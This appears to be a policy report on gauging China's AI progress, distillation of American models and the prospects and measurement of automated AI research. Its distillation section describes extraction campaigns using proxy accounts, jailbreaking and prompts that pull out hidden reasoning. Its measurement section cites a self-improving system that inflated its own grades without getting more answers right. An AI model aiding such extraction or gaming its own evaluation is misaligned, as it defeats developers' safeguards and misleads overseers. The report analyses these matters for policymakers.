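Research papers can show that a company is making advances of its own. Chan points to DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a method that reduces the computing and memory a model needs to handle text. Z.ai, a competitor, has adopted it, which is better evidence that it works than DeepSeek's own results. But companies choose what to publish and may keep their most valuable methods secret. If a company stops publishing on a subject, it may have found something important or lost interest.

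Job advertisements are weaker evidence. A developer that advertises for engineers to automate its experiments probably wants to automate them, but the advertisement doesn't show whether it has succeeded. Advertisements are most useful alongside other evidence, such as a new data centre or a run of papers on the same subject.

### How distillation complicates the picture

A distilled model's score is weaker evidence of what its maker could do alone, so forecasts of China's progress depend partly on how much its companies have learned from American models.

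The most specific public figures come from Anthropic, which in February 2026 accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax, although other companies produced the strongest Chinese models of the past year. According to Lawfare, Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. OpenAI has also made accusations. The companies' account records are the best evidence available, but outsiders can't inspect them, and the companies have a commercial interest in the outcome.

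The White House took up the accusation in a memo of 23 April, which Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* recounts. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the government had information about campaigns by foreign entities, mainly in China. He said they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. He also argued that distilled models appear to match American ones but lack their full capabilities. If he is right, well-known benchmarks could make Chinese models look closer to the frontier than they are.

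On 8 September, the FBI, the NSA and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. According to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*, the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, listed the models each had targeted, and said the Chinese government was probably aware. The methods included buying access through a grey market of "transfer stations" and prompting models to reveal their hidden reasoning, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*.

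The agencies also claimed, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop, that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. The volume of copied text can't establish that. Developers train frontier models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion would be a tiny part of the total, but a small amount of well-chosen reasoning may teach a model more than a much larger amount of web text. Mahmood thinks DeepSeek's early efforts produced only a few thousand samples.

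### China's reply and the remaining doubts

China rejects the accusations. After the April memo, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called them groundless and said they smeared the achievements of China's AI industry (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). In September, Beijing added that many AI companies use distillation and accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. The American agencies agree that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object to the unauthorized access and the extraction of restricted capabilities. Beijing's point that distillation is common doesn't address those objections.

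Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Korea Times that the allegations were still contested. Chan, who doubts that distillation explains all of China's progress, told the Associated Press that picking out unauthorized distillation from ordinary traffic would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

Mahmood argues that the steadiness of China's lag is a sign of copying, because independent innovation would be unlikely to keep Chinese models a few months behind year after year. But the lag hasn't been very steady, ranging from four to 14 months on the Epoch index he uses. Chinese companies could also stay a few months behind by reading American papers and studying American products. Mahmood points out that DeepSeek's V3 model often called itself ChatGPT, but it might have learned that from the many ChatGPT answers on the open web. He concedes that it is hard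 to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

The evidence that Chinese companies have queried American models on a large scale is fairly strong, since it comes from several competing companies and three agencies, but the evidence on how much they gained is weak. That evidence would be stronger if American companies managed to block the distillers and Chinese models released afterwards fell further behind, although a change in chip supplies at the same time would make the result harder to interpret.

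The Korea Times reported that Anthropic had also accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing some of their users' requests on to Claude. If this is true, someone testing a Chinese company's online service might unknowingly be scoring an American model. Testers can avoid this by running the published weights on their own machines, as CAISI did with V4 Pro.

### What intelligence agencies could add

Intelligence agencies can look for facts that would settle some of these questions. An intercepted message or a human source might reveal when a company finished a model, which could replace a guess about release delay. A human source might also know the model's internal test scores or which military unit uses it. The agencies could also learn whether a supplier delivered what an army ordered, or how many smuggled chips a data centre has installed.

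Such information needs checking too. An engineer may exaggerate a model's abilities to impress a manager, and a score in a stolen document is hard to interpret without the test harness and tasks that produced it. The agencies therefore need people who understand AI testing, which is one reason IFP wants CAISI to advise them on what to collect.

Many of Washington's requests so far concern theft. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April, would require official assessments of attempts to extract capabilities from American models. Mahmood proposes a task force against distillation, run by the NSA's AI Security Center with CAISI and the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats. He also wants the bureau to report regularly to policymakers on new technology and suggests that it study Chinese military software. The China AI Power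 Report Act would use intelligence more broadly, for chips as well as models.

Some of the missing facts are in American companies' records. ChinaTalk argues for requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, so that the government could see how much compute Chinese firms rent. This would narrow the largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate without spying in China, though it would not reveal what the firms were training.

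## Why would automated AI research matter to competition between states?

So far, a country a few months behind in AI has usually had similar models a few months later. Automated AI R&D might change that, because the first country to use AI systems to do the research that produces better AI systems could start improving its models faster than its rival and keep extending its lead.

The argument has five steps:

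1. AI research is mostly work on computers, such as writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results, and AI systems can already do part of it.
2. As the systems improve, they can do more of the research, and do it faster than people.
3. The research produces better systems, which then do the next round.
4. If each round speeds up the next, a country that starts the loop early pulls away from one that starts late.
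5. A large enough lead in AI gives a country a lead in military or economic power.

Most of the disagreement is about whether each round would really speed up the next.

### Who makes the argument

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the most prominent recent version of this argument. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. (The first author is Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI, not Kyle Chan of Brookings.) They use "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They think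 preliminary evidence suggests that one is possible, but they don't claim that it will happen.

They argue that a state could use such an explosion to turn "a modest lead in military R&D or operations into a decisive one", for example in cyberspace. A rival that expected this might threaten or take pre-emptive action. The argument could therefore cause a crisis even if it is wrong. For example, if the Chinese government believed that an American company was about to start a runaway loop, it would have a reason to sabotage the company's data centres.

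Ho and Whitfill (2025) write in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that economic and military power might become much more concentrated in a few companies or nations. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that small differences in technical skill could turn into large differences in power, and they name the US government as one possible beneficiary.

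The concern extends beyond the United States. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, the EU's AI Act also highlights it, and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is among the researchers who have warned about AI that improves itself.

Some of these people expect full automation soon. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the 22 authors, thinks there is at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved (Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*). His forecast doesn't cover how much progress would then speed up.

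### A worked example

Suppose two countries measure AI ability by the length of the tasks their best models can finish, and this length doubles every four months in both. If one country trails by eight months, or two doublings, the leader's models can finish tasks four times as long.

The follower's ability at the start is set to 1. The leader now automates its research, and its ability starts doubling every two months. The follower continues as before until month 8, when it either automates its research too or carries on without automation.

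| Month | Leader's ability | Follower's ability | Leader's advantage | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 times | 8 months |
| 4 | 16 | 2 | 8 times | 8 months |
| 8 | 64 | 4 | 16 times | 8 months |
| 16, if the follower automates in month 8 | 1,024 | 64 | 16 times | 8 months |
| 16, if it doesn't | 1,024 | 16 | 64 times | 12 months |

By month 8 the leader's advantage has grown from fourfold to sixteenfold, but the lag is still eight months, because the follower has only just reached the level the leader had when it automated its AI research.

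If the follower then automates, the advantage stays at 16 times. That is four doublings, which take eight months at two months each. The lag is therefore eight months again, so anyone who looked only at the lag would see no change.

A government would learn more by also estimating how long the follower, at its current pace, would need to reach the leader's present level. At the start, it would need eight months. In month 8, it would need 16 months if it hasn't automated its AI research, and eight if it has.

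AI that can finish tasks 16 times as long doesn't make a country 16 times as powerful. A model might design a better missile in an afternoon, but the army would still need a test range, a factory and suppliers. Chan and colleagues concede that even superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments and supply chains take time. Hacking depends much less on factories, so a lead in AI would probably increase a country's power fastest there.

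### When does the loop sustain itself?

The example assumes that the leader can keep doubling every two months. But researchers tend to solve the easier problems first, so the remaining ones are harder. If better AI exactly makes up for this, the pace holds. If it more than makes up for it, progress speeds up without extra people or chips. If it falls short, progress slows unless the developer adds more people or chips.

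Cunningham and colleagues state the condition in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. They look at algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the compute. They ask how much a 1% gain in efficiency increases the amount of new improvement that follows. Steady percentage growth requires an increase of exactly 1%, because 10% of a larger number is a larger number. Anything above 1% produces what they call self-sustaining acceleration. In symbols, the condition is

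s + (a × b) > 1,

where s is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, b is how much better algorithms raise a model's ability, and a is how much greater ability speeds up research. Without help from AI, only s remains, and economists have found it to be well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. The effects a and b multiply, so one weak link weakens the whole loop. A model that gets better at law but no better at research adds almost nothing.

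The condition for acceleration can also hold for a while and then fail. Suppose that half the cost of training comes from a process AI can improve and half from one it can't. Even if AI made the first process free, the total cost would only halve. A government that mistook a temporary speedup in a rival's progress for lasting acceleration would overestimate the rival's future lead.

The time each round of self-improvement takes also matters. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the gain from each round, the growing difficulty of further progress, and the delay before an improvement speeds up research. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), argues that others have neglected the time per round, and that runaway growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. Large training runs can take three months or more. An eight-month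 lag amounts to fewer than three rounds if each takes three months, but eight rounds if developers cut that time to one month.

### Is today's loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues calculate, very roughly, that it is not. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and rewrite the condition as a product of three numbers:

returns to research × productivity gain per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1.

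They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. Epoch's data suggest that a model gains about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for every 2.7-fold increase in efficiency, which is one unit on the logarithmic scale they use. Each extra ECI point must therefore make AI research at least 15% more productive (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

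The estimate of the actual gain starts in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the Claude model released that month, and Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have made them roughly ten times as productive.

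Even the 9% is probably too high. The authors think the fourfold estimate is very likely exaggerated, and it comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. With those figures, the same calculation gives 2 to 4% per point, so the loop would have to be about three and a half to seven times stronger. The futurist Ramez Naam calculated separately that it would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger (*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*).

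These figures are averages over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### What might happen after full automation

Chan and colleagues accept that today's gains fall short, and ask what would happen once AI did all the research. The size of the research workforce would then depend on how efficient the software was. If a developer halved the compute each automated researcher needed, it could run twice as many on the same chips.

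Progress then accelerates if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1, because the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the research. Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues averaged the underlying numbers and found that each doubling of software quality would make progress about 31% faster. The first doubling would take 4.5 months, the second about 3.4 and the third about 2.6. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

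This would change the contest between two countries. Suppose the follower is eight months behind, automates at the same level as the leader did, and has just as much compute. It then follows the same path and stays eight months behind. But the leader's software starts out about 3.4 times as good as the follower's and is roughly 90 times as good by month 17. Unlike in the earlier example, the follower can't stop the leader's advantage from growing by automating too.

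However, the estimates of r are uncertain. For two of the three research areas, the 90% range includes values below 1. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have depended on extra chips. If r is below 1, the leader runs into the hard problems first, and its advantage shrinks once both countries have automated. If r is exactly 1, the value Cunningham and colleagues use for their own measure of returns, progress would continue at a steady pace.

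### Where experts agree and disagree

CSET's workshop report, *When AI Builds AI*, starts from common ground. Leading AI companies already use AI in their research and are using it more, often with new models they haven't released to the public. An extreme acceleration is possible, which makes automated research "a potential source of major strategic surprise" and justifies preparing for it now, which better data would make easier.

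New data might not settle the experts' disagreement. If a company's AI wrote all its code but its models improved no faster than before, someone who thinks chips limit the pace of progress would take this as confirmation. But others might think the few remaining human tasks were holding back progress, and they would expect it to speed up sharply as soon as AI took over those tasks. Because the data would fit both views, a government might be unable to tell in advance whether a rival country will have an intelligence explosion.

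### Would chips set the pace?

Testing an improvement to AI costs much more than thinking of one. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 R&D compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments. If AI came up with a hundred times as many ideas, researchers would have to wait for chips to test most of them.

Some ideas also show their value only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small gains in small ones. If experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce explosive AI progress. More efficient algorithms don't solve this problem by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion.

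Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, goes further in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* and calls the idea that AI will start producing better AI by itself "nonsense". He says a system would also have to improve its own training and hardware, and test itself exhaustively in the real world. Hardware is the hardest part to speed up, because building a chip factory takes years.

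Researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones. If AI improved those predictions, developers would need fewer large experiments. Revenue from better AI can also pay for more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that this economic loop can reinforce the technological one, in which AI improves AI research, though buying and installing chips takes longer than changing software.

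Bentley also demands more than the argument requires, because AI could speed up progress by doing most of the research while people still built the chips and ran some of the tests. Chan and colleagues note that, in theory, sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could produce explosive progress even if some tasks resisted automation. Nobody has good data on which tasks would resist it.

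If chips limit how fast AI research advances, having the most chips matters more than automating first. That currently favours the United States, which has about seven times as much compute as China. A sudden runaway would be less likely, but China would still be at a disadvantage.

### Would the follower simply copy the leader?

Chinese companies have stayed within months of American ones despite having far fewer chips. They can learn from American research and models, and anyone can download open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by about four months. If one of those models could do AI research well, every country with enough chips could run its own automated researchers. The leader's faster progress would then speed up the follower's progress too. Chan and colleagues agree that the spread of technology could help keep any one country from dominating.

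A leader that automated its research might keep its best models private and use them to build the next ones. Outsiders couldn't distill those models because they couldn't query them. IFP warns that the gap between a company's internal models and its public ones could widen as research speeds up. Even if the follower stayed four months behind, the leader would gain more ability in those four months than it does now.

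A follower that copies a model also needs chips to run it. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million top researchers if expert-level systems needed no more computing power than today's. They divide the 10 trillion tokens that OpenAI can generate each day by the half a million that a model uses to do one day of a researcher's work. The plausible range is 2 million to 200 million. A follower with the same model but a seventh of the chips could run about 3 million.

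That advantage might be smaller than it seems. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that running more copies in parallel solves many problems faster but helps much less with solving hard ones. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly as copies are added. If he is right, the trailing country would lose little by having fewer copies, and the loop would be weaker in both countries.

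### Would the gains be general?

Automated AI research might improve only some kinds of ability. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) challenges what he calls the natural inference that general superintelligence would arrive soon after companies automated AI research. A system can quickly learn to write faster training code because a computer can check the result at once, but it is much harder to check whether advice to a general or a finance minister was good.

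Cunningham and colleagues think a near-term acceleration in easily checked tasks, such as programming and mathematics, is more likely than one across all tasks. They add that a system working on easily checked tasks might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help it with other tasks.

If AI progress accelerated only in a narrow range of tasks, the economic effects would be limited, but it could still matter to armed forces. AI could improve at hacking through rapid trial and error, because it is easy to check whether an attempt got into a system. A country could therefore gain a large advantage in cyberspace even if its models remained mediocre at running a business or planning a military campaign.

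### Where is the acceleration?

If AI is already speeding up AI research, the best models should be improving faster than before. Naam saw no sign of this in September, and the Epoch index had shown no recent speed-up as of August. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had concluded in May that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much.

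The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that progress has accelerated, but find that each further step requires more research spending. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, they conclude that new ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

People who expect the feedback loop to take off can answer that it may stay below the threshold for years and cross it only when AI takes over enough of the work. The lack of acceleration so far is therefore weak evidence about the future. But this answer would be just as plausible if the loop were never going to reach the threshold, so they also need positive evidence that it will.

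There is some evidence that AI progress is accelerating. Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had moved onto a steeper trend. More recently, METR reported on Anthropic's internal progress. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause an acceleration in late 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%.

This is the best answer so far to Naam's point, which he made before the report came out. But the report covers one company, uses that company's own index of ability, and relies on data that outsiders can't check. METR calls the 80% figure a guess. The acceleration may not show up in the Epoch index because the two indexes measure different things, or because Anthropic's progress is unusual.

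Several forecasters now expect fully automated research sooner than they did before. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks they are right to move their forecasts earlier, but that some are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a system that can fully automate AI R&D in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

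## How can autonomous research and self-improvement be measured?

The House committee asked about AI that improves itself "without human intervention", but developers hand over decisions to AI systems a few at a time. A useful measurement therefore has to show which decisions the AI system makes and which ones people still make.

### Five levels of autonomy

A Chinese paper from September 2026, *The Last AI Built by Humans*, divides this handover into five levels. Its 35 authors include researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) and CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describe what the AI system does at each level:

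| Level | What the AI system does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out improvements that people designed | Find the model's weaknesses and design the fixes |
| 2 | Diagnoses its own weaknesses and chooses how to fix them | Decide what the model should learn next |
| 3 | Decides what new information or experience it needs | Decide how the model should change after release |
| 4 | Adapts itself after release | Design the process by which the model improves |
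| 5 | Redesigns the improvement process | Can still set objectives, protect the tests, grant resources and veto releases |

For Levels 1 to 4, the last column lists decisions that pass to the AI system only at a higher level.

A Level 5 system would not necessarily meet the committee's condition, because people might approve every release. A Level 1 system might literally meet it by running a human-designed procedure overnight with nobody watching. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, told Live Science that the paper describes "a gradual handover of responsibility", so there may never be an obvious last model built by humans.

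One system can also work at several levels. The robotics paper *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) places its own system at the first three and does not claim the fifth. The Chinese team expects software to offer the clearest path to higher levels, because feedback is slower and more expensive in robotics, science and medicine.

The team sorted 491 existing papers by level. It put about three-quarters of them at Levels 1 and 2, and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, at Level 5. Sustaining gains over successive generations of models remains an open problem, according to The Rundown AI, so the Level 5 count doesn't mean that 29 groups have AI that keeps building better successors.

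### Has the system become better at improving?

A system can improve a model without getting better at making improvements. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) therefore separates product claims from process claims. A product claim is that the final system beats the starting one. A process claim is that the gains build up over several rounds, that they recur when someone reruns the whole loop, or that the "improver", the procedure that proposes changes, has become better.

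Suppose an AI system spends three rounds improving a coding assistant and also rewrites the instructions it follows when looking for improvements. The assistant's score rises from 50% to 70%. The new instructions may have helped, or three rounds of search with the old ones might have done just as well. To find out, a tester can run the system with each set of instructions, using the same starting assistant and the same budget, then compare the two resulting assistants on new tasks. Chen and colleagues call this a swap test. Evidence of a self-reinforcing loop would require repeated swap tests in which the advantage from each new set of instructions kept growing.

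Few researchers run such tests. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only 22% checked the results of at least two reruns of the full loop. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improver, only four compared an earlier improver with a later one, giving both the same starting point and budget.

Fresh tasks matter because a self-improving system can get better at passing its own grading without getting better at the tasks. In one study that Chen and colleagues cite, a model graded its own answers and accepted more and more of them, while the share that was correct stayed the same.

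### Benchmarks of research work

Most public tests measure pieces of research that a computer can score. MLE-Bench enters AI agents in 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a given dataset, and compares them with the human entrants. RE-Bench compares agents with human experts on seven research engineering problems under time limits. Most experts can make progress on a problem in eight hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. OpenAI's PaperBench asks agents to reproduce published AI papers.

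More recent benchmarks use tasks that are closer to what AI developers do. In PostTrainBench, an agent has a fixed amount of time to post-train a small language model, which means training it further after its initial training on a large body of text. The agent's score is the small model's performance on a question-answering test. In MLS-Bench, agents have to devise better machine-learning methods, and the benchmark compares their results with those of human experts.

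*EvoMaster* (2026) describes one attempt at a PostTrainBench task, in which an agent had to improve a small Google model's score on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. The agent's first version scored zero because it had been trained to end its answers in a format that the scoring program didn't recognize. The agent worked this out, rewrote the training data and produced a valid model. The whole attempt took 50 steps. AI engineers find and fix faults like this as part of their job. But the benchmark's designers had chosen the goal, so the agent didn't have to decide whether GPQA was worth improving on.

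Agents can do very well when someone has set a goal like that. The company Prime Intellect reports that its agents beat the human baseline in a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The ability to choose a promising question, or to recognize that an approach has failed, is much harder to test automatically.

Benchmark scores can also hide human help. According to the PostTrainBench leaderboard, someone manually prompted GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time ran out. Like other benchmarks, public research benchmarks are also open to contamination, and their scores depend on the harness.

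### Time horizons

METR's time horizon puts tasks of very different difficulty on one scale by measuring how long they take skilled people. Its original set ran from programming steps that take a few seconds to the RE-Bench problems. METR then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. If success falls smoothly as tasks get longer, the chance of completing a task is roughly

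p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and k describes how quickly success falls.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply that each doubling of a task's length cuts the model's odds of success by about a third. At that rate, Opus 4.5 would succeed about a third of the time on a task that takes a person 16 hours. A government that wants to know when a rival could let a model do research unattended should probably care more about the 80% figure.

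METR can no longer give firm values for the strongest models because it has too few long tasks. When a model completes almost every task, there are too few failures to estimate where its success rate drops to half. The upper end of METR's range for Opus 4.5 was already over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above that level unreliable with its current tasks. Adding tasks that take people weeks would help, but it would require paying skilled people to spend weeks on each one.

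Even with better tasks, a time horizon wouldn't show how much a company relies on its model. Two companies using the same model could leave very different amounts of their research to it.

### Giving agents an open research question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on open-ended research, which benchmarks leave out. They took research questions from two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but were not yet public, so agents couldn't look up or remember the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model usually receives. The original authors graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

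The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source harness called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, credits for renting chips, and web access. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own early ideas, then abandoned them after weak tests on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents also asked AI reviewers to judge their drafts. Their own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance, and they responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

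Before seeing these results, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question about the engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, which was too pessimistic. Their median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance was 30%.

Kirgis and colleagues also recorded what people did during the runs, which included fixing a bug in the harness, extending the deadline by 24 hours, and asking the agents to rewrite papers that were too hard to read. People had already written the questions and set the budgets. A record like this is more informative about an agent's autonomy than the label "autonomous", and a government could ask for one whenever a developer claims that a system worked alone.

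Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were grading. Some of the team's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected the study's design or interpretation. They repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, and saw similar failures, so the original harness probably wasn't the main cause. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research, and stronger models have come out since.

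It is also unclear how far the result applies to progress at AI companies. If most improvement there comes from steady work on well-defined targets, agents could speed it up a lot without writing a good conference paper.

### Small demonstrations

Several groups have built systems that do one part of AI development with little human help. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a team at Amazon, reports that AI agents post-trained a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model for a competition based on logic puzzles. In each of four rounds, eight agents started from the same training setup and tried different changes. Another agent read the results and planned the next round.

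The human-built starting point scored 0.80. The agents raised this to 0.86, which put the system eighth out of about 4,000 entries. The best human entry scored 0.87.

In the third round, the agents raised the score on their internal test from 0.84 to 0.93, but their competition score rose only from 0.84 to 0.85. The system flagged the internal score as misleading and changed its plan. In the last round, the internal score fell to 0.89 and the competition score peaked. Shi and colleagues consider this stronger evidence of discovery than the final ranking, because the system changed what it was maximizing.

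However, people had built and checked the training setup and written rules that the planning agent couldn't change. The agents also used the competition's public leaderboard to guide their search. Chen and colleagues' standard requires a score on tasks the system never used to choose between changes, so the 0.86 doesn't meet it, although Shi and colleagues call the score "held-out". Shi and colleagues ran the full campaign only once. The loop also wasn't recursive in the sense that worries governments, because the improved model didn't take over the research in the next round.

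Other demonstrations also need careful interpretation. *EvoTrainer* (2026) scored 4.39 points higher on a software test than a training method designed by people. But according to *AutoRL* (2026), which describes a related system, people still confirmed each training launch and each promotion of a new version.

Anthropic gave agents an unsolved AI safety problem, whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers made modest progress in about a week, while the agents came close to solving it in over 800 cumulative hours, according to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*. That result is more impressive than a gain of a few points, but people set the problem and a computer could score the answer.

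### What companies measure about themselves

AI companies have better evidence than any benchmark provides. They know whether a person or an AI wrote each piece of code, how long projects take, how often engineers have to step in, and what their unreleased models can do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that an AI system can't yet design and develop its successor on its own, but that AI is already speeding up the company's work.

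These are the main published figures:

| Measure | Figure | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Code that Anthropic's engineers merge per day | About 8 times as much as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Output per person at Anthropic | About 4 times, in a survey of 130 employees | The employees |
| Share of Anthropic's AI R&D that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic, using its own models |
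| OpenAI's "automated research intern" | Reached in September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's pace of improvement | 1.9 times the pace before October 2025 | METR, using Anthropic's data and index |

Anthropic published the 26% figure in a September 2026 post about measuring the pace of AI development. The share had been under 1% in February. People still supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the index will be too high if they overrate Claude's contributions. It could still show the trend correctly if they overrate them to the same degree every month, but outsiders can't check that without seeing the work.

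Anthropic also measures how much Claude can speed up the code used to train models. The speedup is easier to verify, since anyone with the code can time it before and after. But people choose what Claude should speed up, so the result is better evidence of engineering skill than of independence.

OpenAI's announcement, *Research acceleration*, defines its "intern" as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. OpenAI judged by its own measurements that it had reached this goal. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people still had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. This kind of intervention rate is closer to what the House committee wants to know than most benchmark scores, but it would also help to know whether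 people were fixing minor errors or rescuing the whole project.

Outside reviewers have had mixed success checking such claims. METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated R&D in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the risk report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic hadn't published.

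METR had much better access for its later study of Anthropic's progress. Its researchers worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, examined data on training and unreleased models, and interviewed staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. Anthropic's estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. METR's was higher because it included newer models that the company hadn't released. Anyone who could study only the public models would therefore have underestimated the acceleration.

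Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, argued in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. That concern is reasonable, but a foreign government deciding whether to believe the estimate has to rely on METR's judgement.

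### Why a share of the work is not a speed-up

If the 26% figure referred to researchers' time and Claude did its part instantly, the other 74% would take as long as before, so a project would finish about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The gain would be smaller if people had to check Claude's work.

The share of code written by AI is even easier to misread. If writing code takes 40% of an engineer's time and Claude writes 80% of the code without using any of the engineer's time, the engineer saves 32% of the working day. The engineer then works about 1.5 times as fast, not five times.

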